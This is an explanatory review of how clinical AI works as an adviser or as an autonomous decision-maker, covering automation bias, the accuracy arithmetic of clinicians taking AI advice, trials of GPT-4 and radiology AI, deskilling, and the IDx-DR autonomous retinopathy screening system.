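# Clinical AI as adviser or as autonomous decision-maker, and how the presentation of its predictions changes what clinicians do

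## What it means for an AI to advise or to act, and how the difference is measured

Clinical AI is software that learns patterns from the records, images or signals of past patients and applies them to a new one, usually to estimate how likely a disease or a sudden decline is. Hospitals use it to read X-rays and electrocardiograms, to identify patients who are getting worse and, more recently, to suggest diagnoses in plain language. If a clinician receives the estimate and decides what to do with it, the system is giving advice, also called decision support. If the estimate takes effect for the patient before any clinician has looked at the case, the system is autonomous. The model may be the same in both cases, but they differ in whether a clinician can catch a wrong output before it affects the patient. When a clinician can, it also matters whether the output is presented as an order or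 a hint, whether it includes a confidence figure, and whether the clinician sees it before or after forming a view.

A clinician knows things that aren't in the record and can catch the AI's mistakes. But review reduces accuracy when the clinician overrules an AI that was right, or gives up a correct answer for its wrong suggestion. Finding out which effect is larger requires a way to count both.

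### One prediction, four arrangements

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and delaying treatment is dangerous. Suppose a 68-year-old woman is recovering from bowel surgery, and a model estimates her risk of sepsis in the next six hours at 30%.

In the mildest arrangement, the hospital only displays that figure in her chart, next to her temperature and blood pressure, and sends no alert. A doctor has to open the chart to see it. The doctor then decides whether it matters, and can correct the model by discounting a figure that is too high or worrying about a patient whose figure is too low.

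The system can turn the figure into a recommendation to take blood cultures and start antibiotics. Nothing happens until a clinician agrees, so a clinician has the chance to reject a false alarm. But if the model puts a septic patient's risk at 3%, no recommendation appears, and the only safeguard is a nurse or doctor noticing that she looks ill.

Next, the hospital lets the software place the orders itself, and they take effect after twenty minutes unless a clinician objects. The clinician can still stop a false alarm, but has to notice it in time. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, calls a device autonomous when it offers no means of timely intervention, and a veto that lapses while the only doctor on the ward is busy with a cardiac arrest comes close to that. If the order takes effect and nobody has opened the case, the system has acted autonomously, even if it had a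 veto button. Clinicians are also prone to what *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* calls automation complacency: people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending.

In the last arrangement the orders go straight through. No clinician has the job of stopping an error in this patient's case before it reaches her. Whoever tested the model and set its alarm threshold could have prevented it earlier, and whoever audits the results may prevent the next one. (A nurse who is about to hang the antibiotic might still balk, but that is luck and not design.)

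Researchers have divided the same range in other ways. The Shared CAIRE project assessed tools that present information, tools that make specific recommendations, and tools that deal with patients outside the consulting room, with a clinician approving or vetoing the result later. Macquarie University's *How machine learning supports clinician decision making* sorts devices on the US market into three levels of autonomy. At the assistive level, the device and the clinician do overlapping work. In breast screening, for example, both look for possible cancers, and the clinician decides which ones to follow up.

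### Errors of the machine and errors of its user

Sensitivity and specificity describe the model by itself. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. If 50 of 1,000 ward patients develop sepsis and the model flags 40 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. If it correctly leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged, its specificity is 90%, but it still raises 95 false alarms alongside 40 true ones. Its accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is 89.5%. A program that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate but would detect no sepsis. Accuracy is a fair summary only when the mix of cases is sensible and the two kinds of error are about equally harmful.

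Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and devices, divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where clinicians follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where clinicians fail to act because the software did not prompt them to. The FDA adds that urgency makes the bias worse because clinicians have too little time to consider anything else, and it includes sepsis alarms among its examples of time-critical software.

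Clinicians make an error of commission when, for example, they accept an electrocardiogram machine's wrong reading of "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm). *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted such readings in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

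The clearest demonstration of omission errors comes from *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), in which 120 senior medical students prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each scenario included one drug that the patient should not have had. Students prescribed that drug in 49.1% of scenarios when no software checked their orders, and in 8.3% when the software gave correct alerts. In a third condition, the software gave no alert for the unsafe drug and warned against a safe one instead. Students then prescribed the unsafe drug in 77.8% of scenarios, more often than with no software at all. They also dropped the safe drug in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts. The experimenters had told all the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and a drug reference was available from the same screen.

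These participants were students responding to fairly simple alerts, but physicians trained in AI have since shown the same weakness with a language model. In a randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions did not.

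*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines under-reliance, the opposite fault, as rejecting correct advice. A doctor who dismisses a true sepsis alarm after six false ones since midnight has under-relied, even if the mistake is understandable.

### The arithmetic of advice

How these faults add up is a matter of simple bookkeeping. Let h be the clinician's unaided accuracy. Let b be the share of cases where only the AI is right, and c the share where only the clinician is right. Advice can do good in the first group and harm in the second. Call s1 the helpful switching rate, the share of b cases in which the clinician changes to the right answer, and s2 the harmful switching rate, the share of c cases in which the clinician abandons the right one. Then

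final accuracy = h + b × s1 − c × s2

on the assumption that no other answers change between right and wrong. Where both were right, the clinician stays right; where both were wrong, talking it over with the machine does not rescue the case.

If a clinician is right 75% of the time and an AI 85% of the time, with independent errors, then b is 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 and c is 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125. If the clinician accepts 60% of the useful corrections and 30% of the harmful ones, the clinician's accuracy with advice is 0.75 + 0.1275 − 0.0338, or about 0.844. That is much better than the clinician alone and slightly worse than the AI alone. If the clinician accepts only 15% of the harmful corrections, accuracy rises to 0.861, slightly better than the AI alone.

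Someone who copied the AI every time would score h + b − c, so the clinician beats the AI only when c × (1 − s2) is larger than b × (1 − s1). That is, the clinician must keep a right answer against bad advice in more cases than they refuse good advice. When s1 is 0.6, this requires s2 to be below about 0.24. A clinician who always knew which advice to take would score 0.9625, so there is a lot to gain in principle.

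Real counts are available from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions each, then saw the answer of a system called CORA along with passages that it had retrieved from guidelines and a textbook, and could revise. (CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could host itself.) Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published figures allow a full breakdown of the 736 decisions:

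| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Changes between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 6 became wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 became right |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 17 became wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | none |

The value of s1 was 64.3%, and s2 was 35.4%. The formula gives 83.4%, which is 0.8 points too high. The gap comes from the six cases in the first row where a physician and CORA agreed on the right answer and the physician then switched to a wrong one. The assumption is therefore not exactly true, but the resulting error is small.

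CORA alone was right on 644 of the 736, or 87.5%, and the assisted physicians did not match it. They kept 31 right answers despite bad advice but rejected 61 pieces of good advice. CORA's errors were also correlated with the physicians' errors. It was right on 91% of the questions that physicians had got right unaided but only 80% of those they had got wrong, presumably because hard questions are hard for everyone. Shared errors reduce both b and c, and a smaller c leaves less room for a clinician to improve on the AI. I would not rely on the exact value of s2, since it is based on 48 decisions and its 95% interval runs from about 22% to 49%.

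None of this can be worked out unless the clinician commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, who proposed the pair of rates that Chanda and colleagues used, point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) that if a clinician ends up agreeing with a correct AI, the final answer alone cannot show whether the advice had any effect. For the same reason, they leave out cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start.

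Comparing switching rates from different papers also requires care, because their denominators may differ. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that individual physicians corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's output. The denominator here is all wrong diagnoses, including those where the AI was also wrong. Counted the same way, the dermatology figure falls from 64.3% to 51.2% (110 of 215).

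Measured over-reliance also depends on which labels are treated as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants judged 50 images for osteoarthritis with AI help, and their over-reliance rate was 15.6% when scored against the dataset's original labels. Excluding the ambiguous images lowered the rate to 11.4%, and scoring the remaining 27 against an independent reference standard lowered it further, to 7.8%. Some of the apparent over-reliance was therefore participants agreeing with an AI that was right when the original label was wrong.

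Presentation affects the arithmetic through s1 and s2. Rewording an alert or adding an explanation doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it may change both rates, often with effects that partly cancel. For example, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right on 75% of trials. With the richest display, which broke the advice down by type of input and added explanations, participants followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, up from 67.8% with the bare recommendation. They overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time, down from 43.8%. They had become more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. The overall share of appropriate responses still rose, from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

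### What each kind of study can show

Most figures of this sort come from experiments without patients. In a vignette study, clinicians judge written or recorded cases, and in a reader study, they interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions. Both let the experimenter show every participant the same cases and plant errors, which would be unethical in real care, so they are the best way to find out whether a particular display changes s1 or s2. They measure the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

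*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten all correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experienced readers, but it doesn't reliably show how often a working product would do so.

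Chanda and colleagues point to another weakness, this one in studies where everyone answers first alone and then with the AI's help. A second look improves some answers by itself, and the design cannot separate that improvement from the AI's contribution. Before-and-after studies have a similar problem. For example, a hospital might switch on a sepsis alert in March and compare deaths in the year before with deaths in the year after. This comparison reflects real patient care and can show whether staff use the alert at all. But the hospital may also have hired nurses, changed its antibiotic policy or begun to record milder cases as sepsis, and any of these can change the death rate.

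Randomised trials in care address this by randomly assigning patients, clinicians or wards to the AI. They provide the strongest evidence that a system changed what happened to patients. (The ChatGPT trial above was also randomised, but it used vignettes, so it did not affect any patient's care.) A trial usually tests a whole package, so a disappointing result may be due to the model, the wording of the alert or the staffing at night. Learning can also distort the comparison. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study in live clinics, found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid common mistakes before it warned them. If the same clinicians also treated the comparison group, the tool would look weaker than it was. A half-hour session with vignettes would not have detected this learning.

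Whatever the study design, the choice of what to measure can mislead. The most common mistake is to measure trust, because a questionnaire is easy to run. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, since a person can distrust an adviser and still take the advice. *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* found no significant correlation between specialists' trust in the AI and their switching decisions, but this was a weak test because hardly anyone reported being willing to switch. Even the better-designed research on reliance provides little direct evidence about medicine, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

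Time is just as ambiguous, because a radiologist who reads faster with AI may be skipping drudgery or may have stopped looking. Even an accurate prediction may not help the patient. A sepsis alarm can be correct but change nothing because the patient is already on the right antibiotic, or because the doctor agrees with it but finds no free bed in intensive care. To show whether patients did better, a study has to measure deaths, organ failure, days in hospital and harm from needless treatment.

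## Clinicians with AI advice compared with the AI alone

To find out whether a clinician's review adds anything, researchers need to score the clinician alone, the clinician with AI advice, and the AI alone on the same cases. Many experiments measure only the first two. In those that measure all three, clinicians tend to score higher with advice than without it, but still lower than the AI alone.

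### Two trials of GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 US physicians in late 2023. About half were fully qualified and the rest were residents, still training in their specialty. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources and 25 to use the usual sources only. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been released publicly, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

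For each case, the physicians filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The researchers then ran GPT-4 alone on the same cases three times, and its median score was 92%. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians working without it, although the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30.

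The physicians did not have to record an answer before opening the chatbot, so nobody can count their helpful and harmful switches. Goh and colleagues suspected the prompts. They had refined their own over several rounds, whereas the physicians had no training in writing them. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists two other candidates, that physicians anchored on their first idea or that they dismissed correct suggestions which contradicted it, and points out that the trial tested none of these. The difference matters for anyone trying to fix the problem. If the prompts were at fault, many physicians never saw the answers that scored 92%, and better software could supply them. If physicians saw those answers and turned them down, better software would give them more good advice to reject. (A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, replaced the plain chatbot with a version of GPT-4 set up to work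 through the diagnosis with the physician.)

The same group's second trial, published in *Nature Medicine* as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, covered management instead of diagnosis: what to test, what to treat and when to wait. These questions often have no single right answer. For example, if a scan happens to show a 2 cm lung nodule, an immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to come back, and repeat scans one who has little time to live. Ninety-two physicians worked through up to five such cases. The cases appeared in stages, and the physicians could not change earlier answers.

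This time the advice improved physicians' scores. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a difference of seven or more points in either direction.

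A score of 43% can't be read like a school mark, because the scoring lists included every answer that expert panels thought reasonable, and nobody would be expected to give them all. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the preprint of this trial, and say there is no cut-off for good care.

GPT-4 may help with diagnosis as well as management, since the management trial found a gain of 12 points on questions that tested diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of both trials, suggests that the difference between their results may come from the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used the chatbot. One trial had six cases and the other had five, so a couple of unusual cases could also account for much of the difference.

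### Pooled results and newer models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report scores for people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The researchers compared people working with the AI to people alone, and then to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. To combine studies with different scoring systems, they expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

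People working with AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. The table includes these results alongside the clinical ones. Scoring differs between rows, so results can only be compared within a row.

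| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management (Goh and colleagues) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Bird images | 81% | 90% | 73% |

The bird task is the only row in which people and AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may well be true of the bird task. If the errors of people and AI were independent, participants must have accepted at least 65% of the useful corrections to reach 90% accuracy, even if they never accepted a harmful one. But the general pattern could also arise without that skill, because people tend to keep their own answers. This loses little accuracy when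 they are more accurate than the AI and a lot when they are less accurate.

It is less certain how far these findings apply to medicine. The pooled experiments tested doctors, students and paid online workers. Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether eleven characteristics of the experiments affected the results, but field of work was not one of them, so they give no separate figure for clinical decisions. On choices between fixed options, which most diagnosis resembles, people working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). On tasks such as writing, the combination showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

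The experiments in that analysis mostly predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. Combinations again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure looks worse than the one from 2024, but the intervals overlap, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. It is also based on just 54 experiments, because only about one in eight had scored the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers, so individual entries may contain mistakes.

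The pattern also appears in clinical work with a model newer than GPT-4. The dermatology system in the table used a 2025 model, and the physicians it advised still performed worse than the system alone.

If clinicians keep responding to advice in the same way, the gap should grow as models improve. The clinician in the earlier worked example nearly matched an AI that was right 85% of the time. If the AI improves to 95% and the clinician's habits stay the same, the clinician's accuracy rises to 88.1%, about 7 points below the AI's. To beat the better AI, the clinician would have to accept more than 84% of its useful corrections, even if they never accepted a harmful one. Clinicians might come to trust a better model more, in which case s1 would rise too.

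### How radiologists combine the AI's reading with their own

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much weight radiologists give to the AI by asking them for probabilities. Right or wrong answers alone would hide this weight. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the experiment's data, reports that the full dataset covers 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays. In the main design, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases. They had the AI's probabilities for half of the cases and the patient's clinical history for half, so they read cases with both, with only one, and with neither.

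Probabilities let us compare the radiologists with an ideal. Suppose 10% of patients who get this kind of X-ray have a certain abnormality. A radiologist examines one image and estimates a 30% chance of it, while the AI, using the image alone, estimates 40%. Averaging these to 35% would be a mistake, because both estimates are well above 10%, so each is evidence of the abnormality.

The correct method uses odds. The starting odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist's 30% is odds of 3 to 7, which is 3.86 times higher, and the AI's 40% is odds of 2 to 3, which is 6 times higher. If the two readings are independent, so that among patients with the same true condition one reading gives no clue to the other, the factors multiply:

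final odds = 1/9 × 3.86 × 6 = 2.57, or a probability of 72%

The radiologist's opinion and the AI's score are rarely independent, because both come from the same image. If a faint shadow worries the radiologist and also raises the AI's score, multiplying the odds by 6 counts the shadow twice. The factor should reflect only the evidence the AI adds to the radiologist's opinion. If that factor is 2, the probability is 46%.

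Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists departed from this ideal in two ways. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent. In the example, a radiologist who gives the AI half its weight (on the log-odds scale) uses a factor of 2.45 instead of 6 and arrives at 51%, close to the correct 46%. If the AI has detected something the radiologist overlooked, and its evidence really is independent, the correct answer is 72%, but the radiologist still arrives at 51%. The two mistakes partly cancel when the AI repeats what the radiologist has already seen, but otherwise the radiologist loses most of the benefit of the AI's prediction.

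Telling radiologists to trust the AI more is therefore risky. It would correct the first mistake but make the second more harmful, because radiologists would then count the evidence they share with the AI twice, at full weight. In the experiment, the AI's predictions did not reliably improve the radiologists' accuracy, although clinical histories did. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

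### Which radiologists benefit

Individual clinicians can differ widely from the average. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied how 140 radiologists from the same experiment assessed 15 kinds of chest X-ray finding. The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the reference probability on a scale of 0 to 100, so a radiologist who says 65 when the reference is 80 has an error of 15.

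Across all findings, the average benefit of AI was close to zero. Its effect on individual radiologists ranged from a 1.3-point increase in error to a 1.4-point decrease. These effects are small partly because most of the findings are rare, so radiologists are usually right to give them a low probability. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

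Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools, alone or together, did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies on three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior readers.

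Radiologists' unaided skill was no better at predicting how much they benefited from AI. Yu and colleagues found a strong but spurious relationship between skill and benefit when they measured both on the same cases, and it disappeared when they used separate cases for each. A radiologist who misjudges several unaided cases through bad luck will probably have more ordinary luck on the same cases with AI, so the AI will seem to have helped a weak reader. Studies that report the largest gains for the weakest clinicians need checking for this error.

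The quality of the AI's prediction mattered more. When it was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors grew by 16.8 points. Such extreme mistakes were rare (371 judgements, against 176,130 in the accurate group), but the radiologists often failed to recognise them. Predictions that were too high reduced radiologists' accuracy more than predictions that were too low by the same amount. The AI showed them only a number, without marking where on the image the problem was, which may have made its mistakes harder to spot.

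Radiologists vary in how they respond to AI in everyday work too. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an approved AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Some rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, and others accepted nearly all of them. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to a particular AI, on cases like those they will see in practice, before deciding who should have it.

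### From a higher score to autonomy

An AI alone may score higher than a clinician who has its help. Goh and colleagues warned readers of their diagnostic trial not to conclude from such a result that clinician review reduces accuracy and should be dropped.

GPT-4 worked from cases that clinicians had already written up. They had interviewed and examined the patient, decided what was relevant and put it in order, which takes considerable diagnostic skill. The researchers also left out very simple cases and extremely rare diseases, so GPT-4's 92% score does not show how it would perform on an ordinary clinic list or on patients whom nobody can diagnose. Even in the "GPT-4 alone" condition, a researcher had to develop the prompt and paste in the case.

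GPT-4's score of 92% is the share of available points it earned, not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly. A correct final diagnosis earned two points, the same as a single well-chosen next step. Much of the rest came from listing findings for and against each possible diagnosis, which language models do thoroughly and physicians with an hour for six cases do not. Goh and colleagues did not report how much of the 92% came from thoroughness, but the management trial offers some evidence. Longer answers scored higher there, by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7.

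Graders in the management trial also gave credit for good suggestions but deducted nothing for bad ones, so a plan with five sensible steps and one dangerous one would lose no points for the danger. In a separate assessment of harm, the researchers judged that 4.2% of answers from physicians with GPT-4 carried a high likelihood of harm, compared with 2.9% from physicians without it. The shares with a medium likelihood were 8.5% and 11.4%, respectively. These results are somewhat reassuring about GPT-4's advice, but they compare two groups of physicians and so cannot show whether GPT-4 would be safe by itself.

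An overall accuracy score treats all errors alike, even though some do more harm than others. For example, an AI assessing 1,000 patients with chest pain might make 50 errors, of which 10 are missed heart attacks and 40 are needless admissions. A doctor assessing the same patients might make 70 errors, of which 4 are missed heart attacks and 66 are needless admissions. The AI is more accurate, at 95% against 93%. But if one missed heart attack is as bad as 50 needless admissions, the AI's errors do as much harm as 540 needless admissions, and the doctor's as much as 266. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that a human who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent rare and very harmful errors. The radiologists who followed the AI's wildest predictions give some reason to doubt that clinicians do prevent them.

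People who favour more autonomy for AI can reasonably reply that the physicians worked from the same tidy summaries as GPT-4 and faced the same graders, so these flaws weaken the absolute scores more than the comparison. That is a fair answer to the complaint about easy or selected cases, but it is less convincing on length and missing context, because those favour GPT-4 in particular.

The complaint about curated inputs may also be getting weaker. According to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, studies have shown that systems built on language models can take a medical history themselves, through conversation. Clinicians would then have less preparatory work, although they would still need to do the physical examination.

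A more general reply is that using AI as an adviser also needs justification. If a clinician with AI does worse than the AI alone, anyone who insists on clinician review should show that it prevents a problem the score doesn't measure. Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion supports a version of this, since they would leave some cases entirely to the AI. The researchers who ran the management trial also see possible uses for language models alone in some clinical situations, but they don't specify which. None of these researchers infers from the scores that an AI should take over all the cases in a specialty.

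Vignette studies cannot take the argument for autonomy much further. GPT-4 scored 92%, but no patient was treated based on its answers, so the trial could not have detected a drug interaction missing from the summary, a patient who refused the recommended test, or an error that went unnoticed for a week. The scores are a good reason to test autonomy for narrow tasks where the software gets its inputs directly, such as reading an image.

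### Unaided skill after working with AI

All of these experiments compare clinicians with and without AI at a single point in time. If using AI gradually weakens clinicians' skills, their review of its advice will be less useful in five years than it is in today's experiments, and they will cope less well when the system is down.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. The share of these procedures that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

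If AI caused that fall, it is serious. But the study compared different patients before and after AI was introduced, and it had no group of endoscopists who went without AI throughout. Once a centre has AI, staff may use it for the patients they are most worried about, which would leave fewer adenomas to find in the unaided procedures. A busier schedule would also lower detection. With only 19 endoscopists, a few performing worse than usual could noticeably change the average. The result justifies concern and a better trial, but it is too weak to estimate how fast skill declines.

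Changes in how clinicians respond to AI are easier to see than changes in what they can do without it. In the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, and 12% by the second year. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned, correctly, that the AI was usually right, or they may have been too busy to check its findings. The rejection rate would fall in either case, and mortality is a crude measure of missed or wrongly diagnosed clots.

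A separate worry is that students may never learn a skill that the software always supplies. Experiments that score students while they use AI cannot test this. Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, for example, shows reliance during use, not a lasting loss of skill. To measure learning, researchers would have to train one group with AI and another without it, then test both without AI on new cases some months later. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the hundreds of experiments in their 2026 analysis do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

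## Systems that act without a clinician's review

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations for people with diabetes. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a study from a German diabetes centre, cites a reduction of about 56% in the risk of blindness with screening and early treatment. But fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

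Their trial tested IDx-DR, which reads photographs of the retina in clinics that have no eye specialist. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore.

### From photograph to referral

Ordinary clinic staff run the examination. In the pivotal trial, the operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training. They took two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Within seconds, a first algorithm checks the four images for focus, colour, exposure and position. If the images aren't good enough after three tries, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and gets three more attempts. About two-thirds of patients needed only one set of photographs,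 and about a quarter needed the drops.

Once the images pass, a second algorithm looks for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines what it finds into a single result. Patients with more than mild retinopathy, or with swelling at the centre of the retina, get a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone else should return in 12 months, as guidelines also recommend for people with mild retinopathy. If the images remain unusable, the system gives no result and the clinic refers the patient.

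### Accuracy in the pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices in 2017. After the clinic staff used the system, specialist photographers took wider, three-dimensional images and scanned each retina to measure its thickness. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the images and scans without knowing the system's result.

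The system's results went to a research contractor, and the clinic staff never saw them. The trial therefore measured the AI's performance alone, as the test of GPT-4 on written cases did, but used input that ordinary staff collected from real patients.

Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had disease that called for a referral. The system flagged 173 of them and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After the planned statistical adjustments, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. It flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy.

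An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stricter reference images and partly to photographs taken by newly trained staff.

Of the 581 patients the system cleared, 25 (4.3%) had referable disease. Of the 238 it flagged, 65 (27%) didn't need a referral. The researchers had recruited extra patients with high blood sugar, so these shares would be different in an ordinary clinic. If only 10% of patients had referable disease, about half of the system's referrals would be unnecessary.

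Another 33 patients had a reference grade but no usable images, and ten of them had referable disease. When these patients are included, the system's sensitivity is 88.0% if the clinic refers everyone with unusable images and 83.2% if it sends them home. Referring them finds ten more cases but also sends 23 patients to a specialist unnecessarily.

No clinician examined these patients under the same conditions, so the trial can't show whether the system is better than a doctor. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases against a similar standard, but those studies involved different patients.

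Measured accuracy also depends on the criteria used to define referable disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, describes a test of IDx-DR 2.0 in a Dutch diabetes programme. The system's sensitivity was 91% under one set of criteria and 68% under another. A clinic that buys the system based on one published figure needs to know which criteria were used.

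### Completed examinations and follow-up

Even an accurate test can't help patients who don't take it. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tested whether offering the AI examination during a routine diabetes appointment would get more young people screened. They randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore either to have the AI examination on the spot or to receive a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, with a scripted explanation of why screening mattered.

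All 81 participants in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 18 of the 82 (22%) in the referral group who did so within six months. This is a large gain in access, but it doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy. The AI group only had to stay another ten minutes, while the referral group had to arrange and attend a separate appointment. Clinic staff could have photographed the eyes on the spot and sent the images to a human grader. Wolf and colleagues considered this as a comparison and recommend it for future trials.

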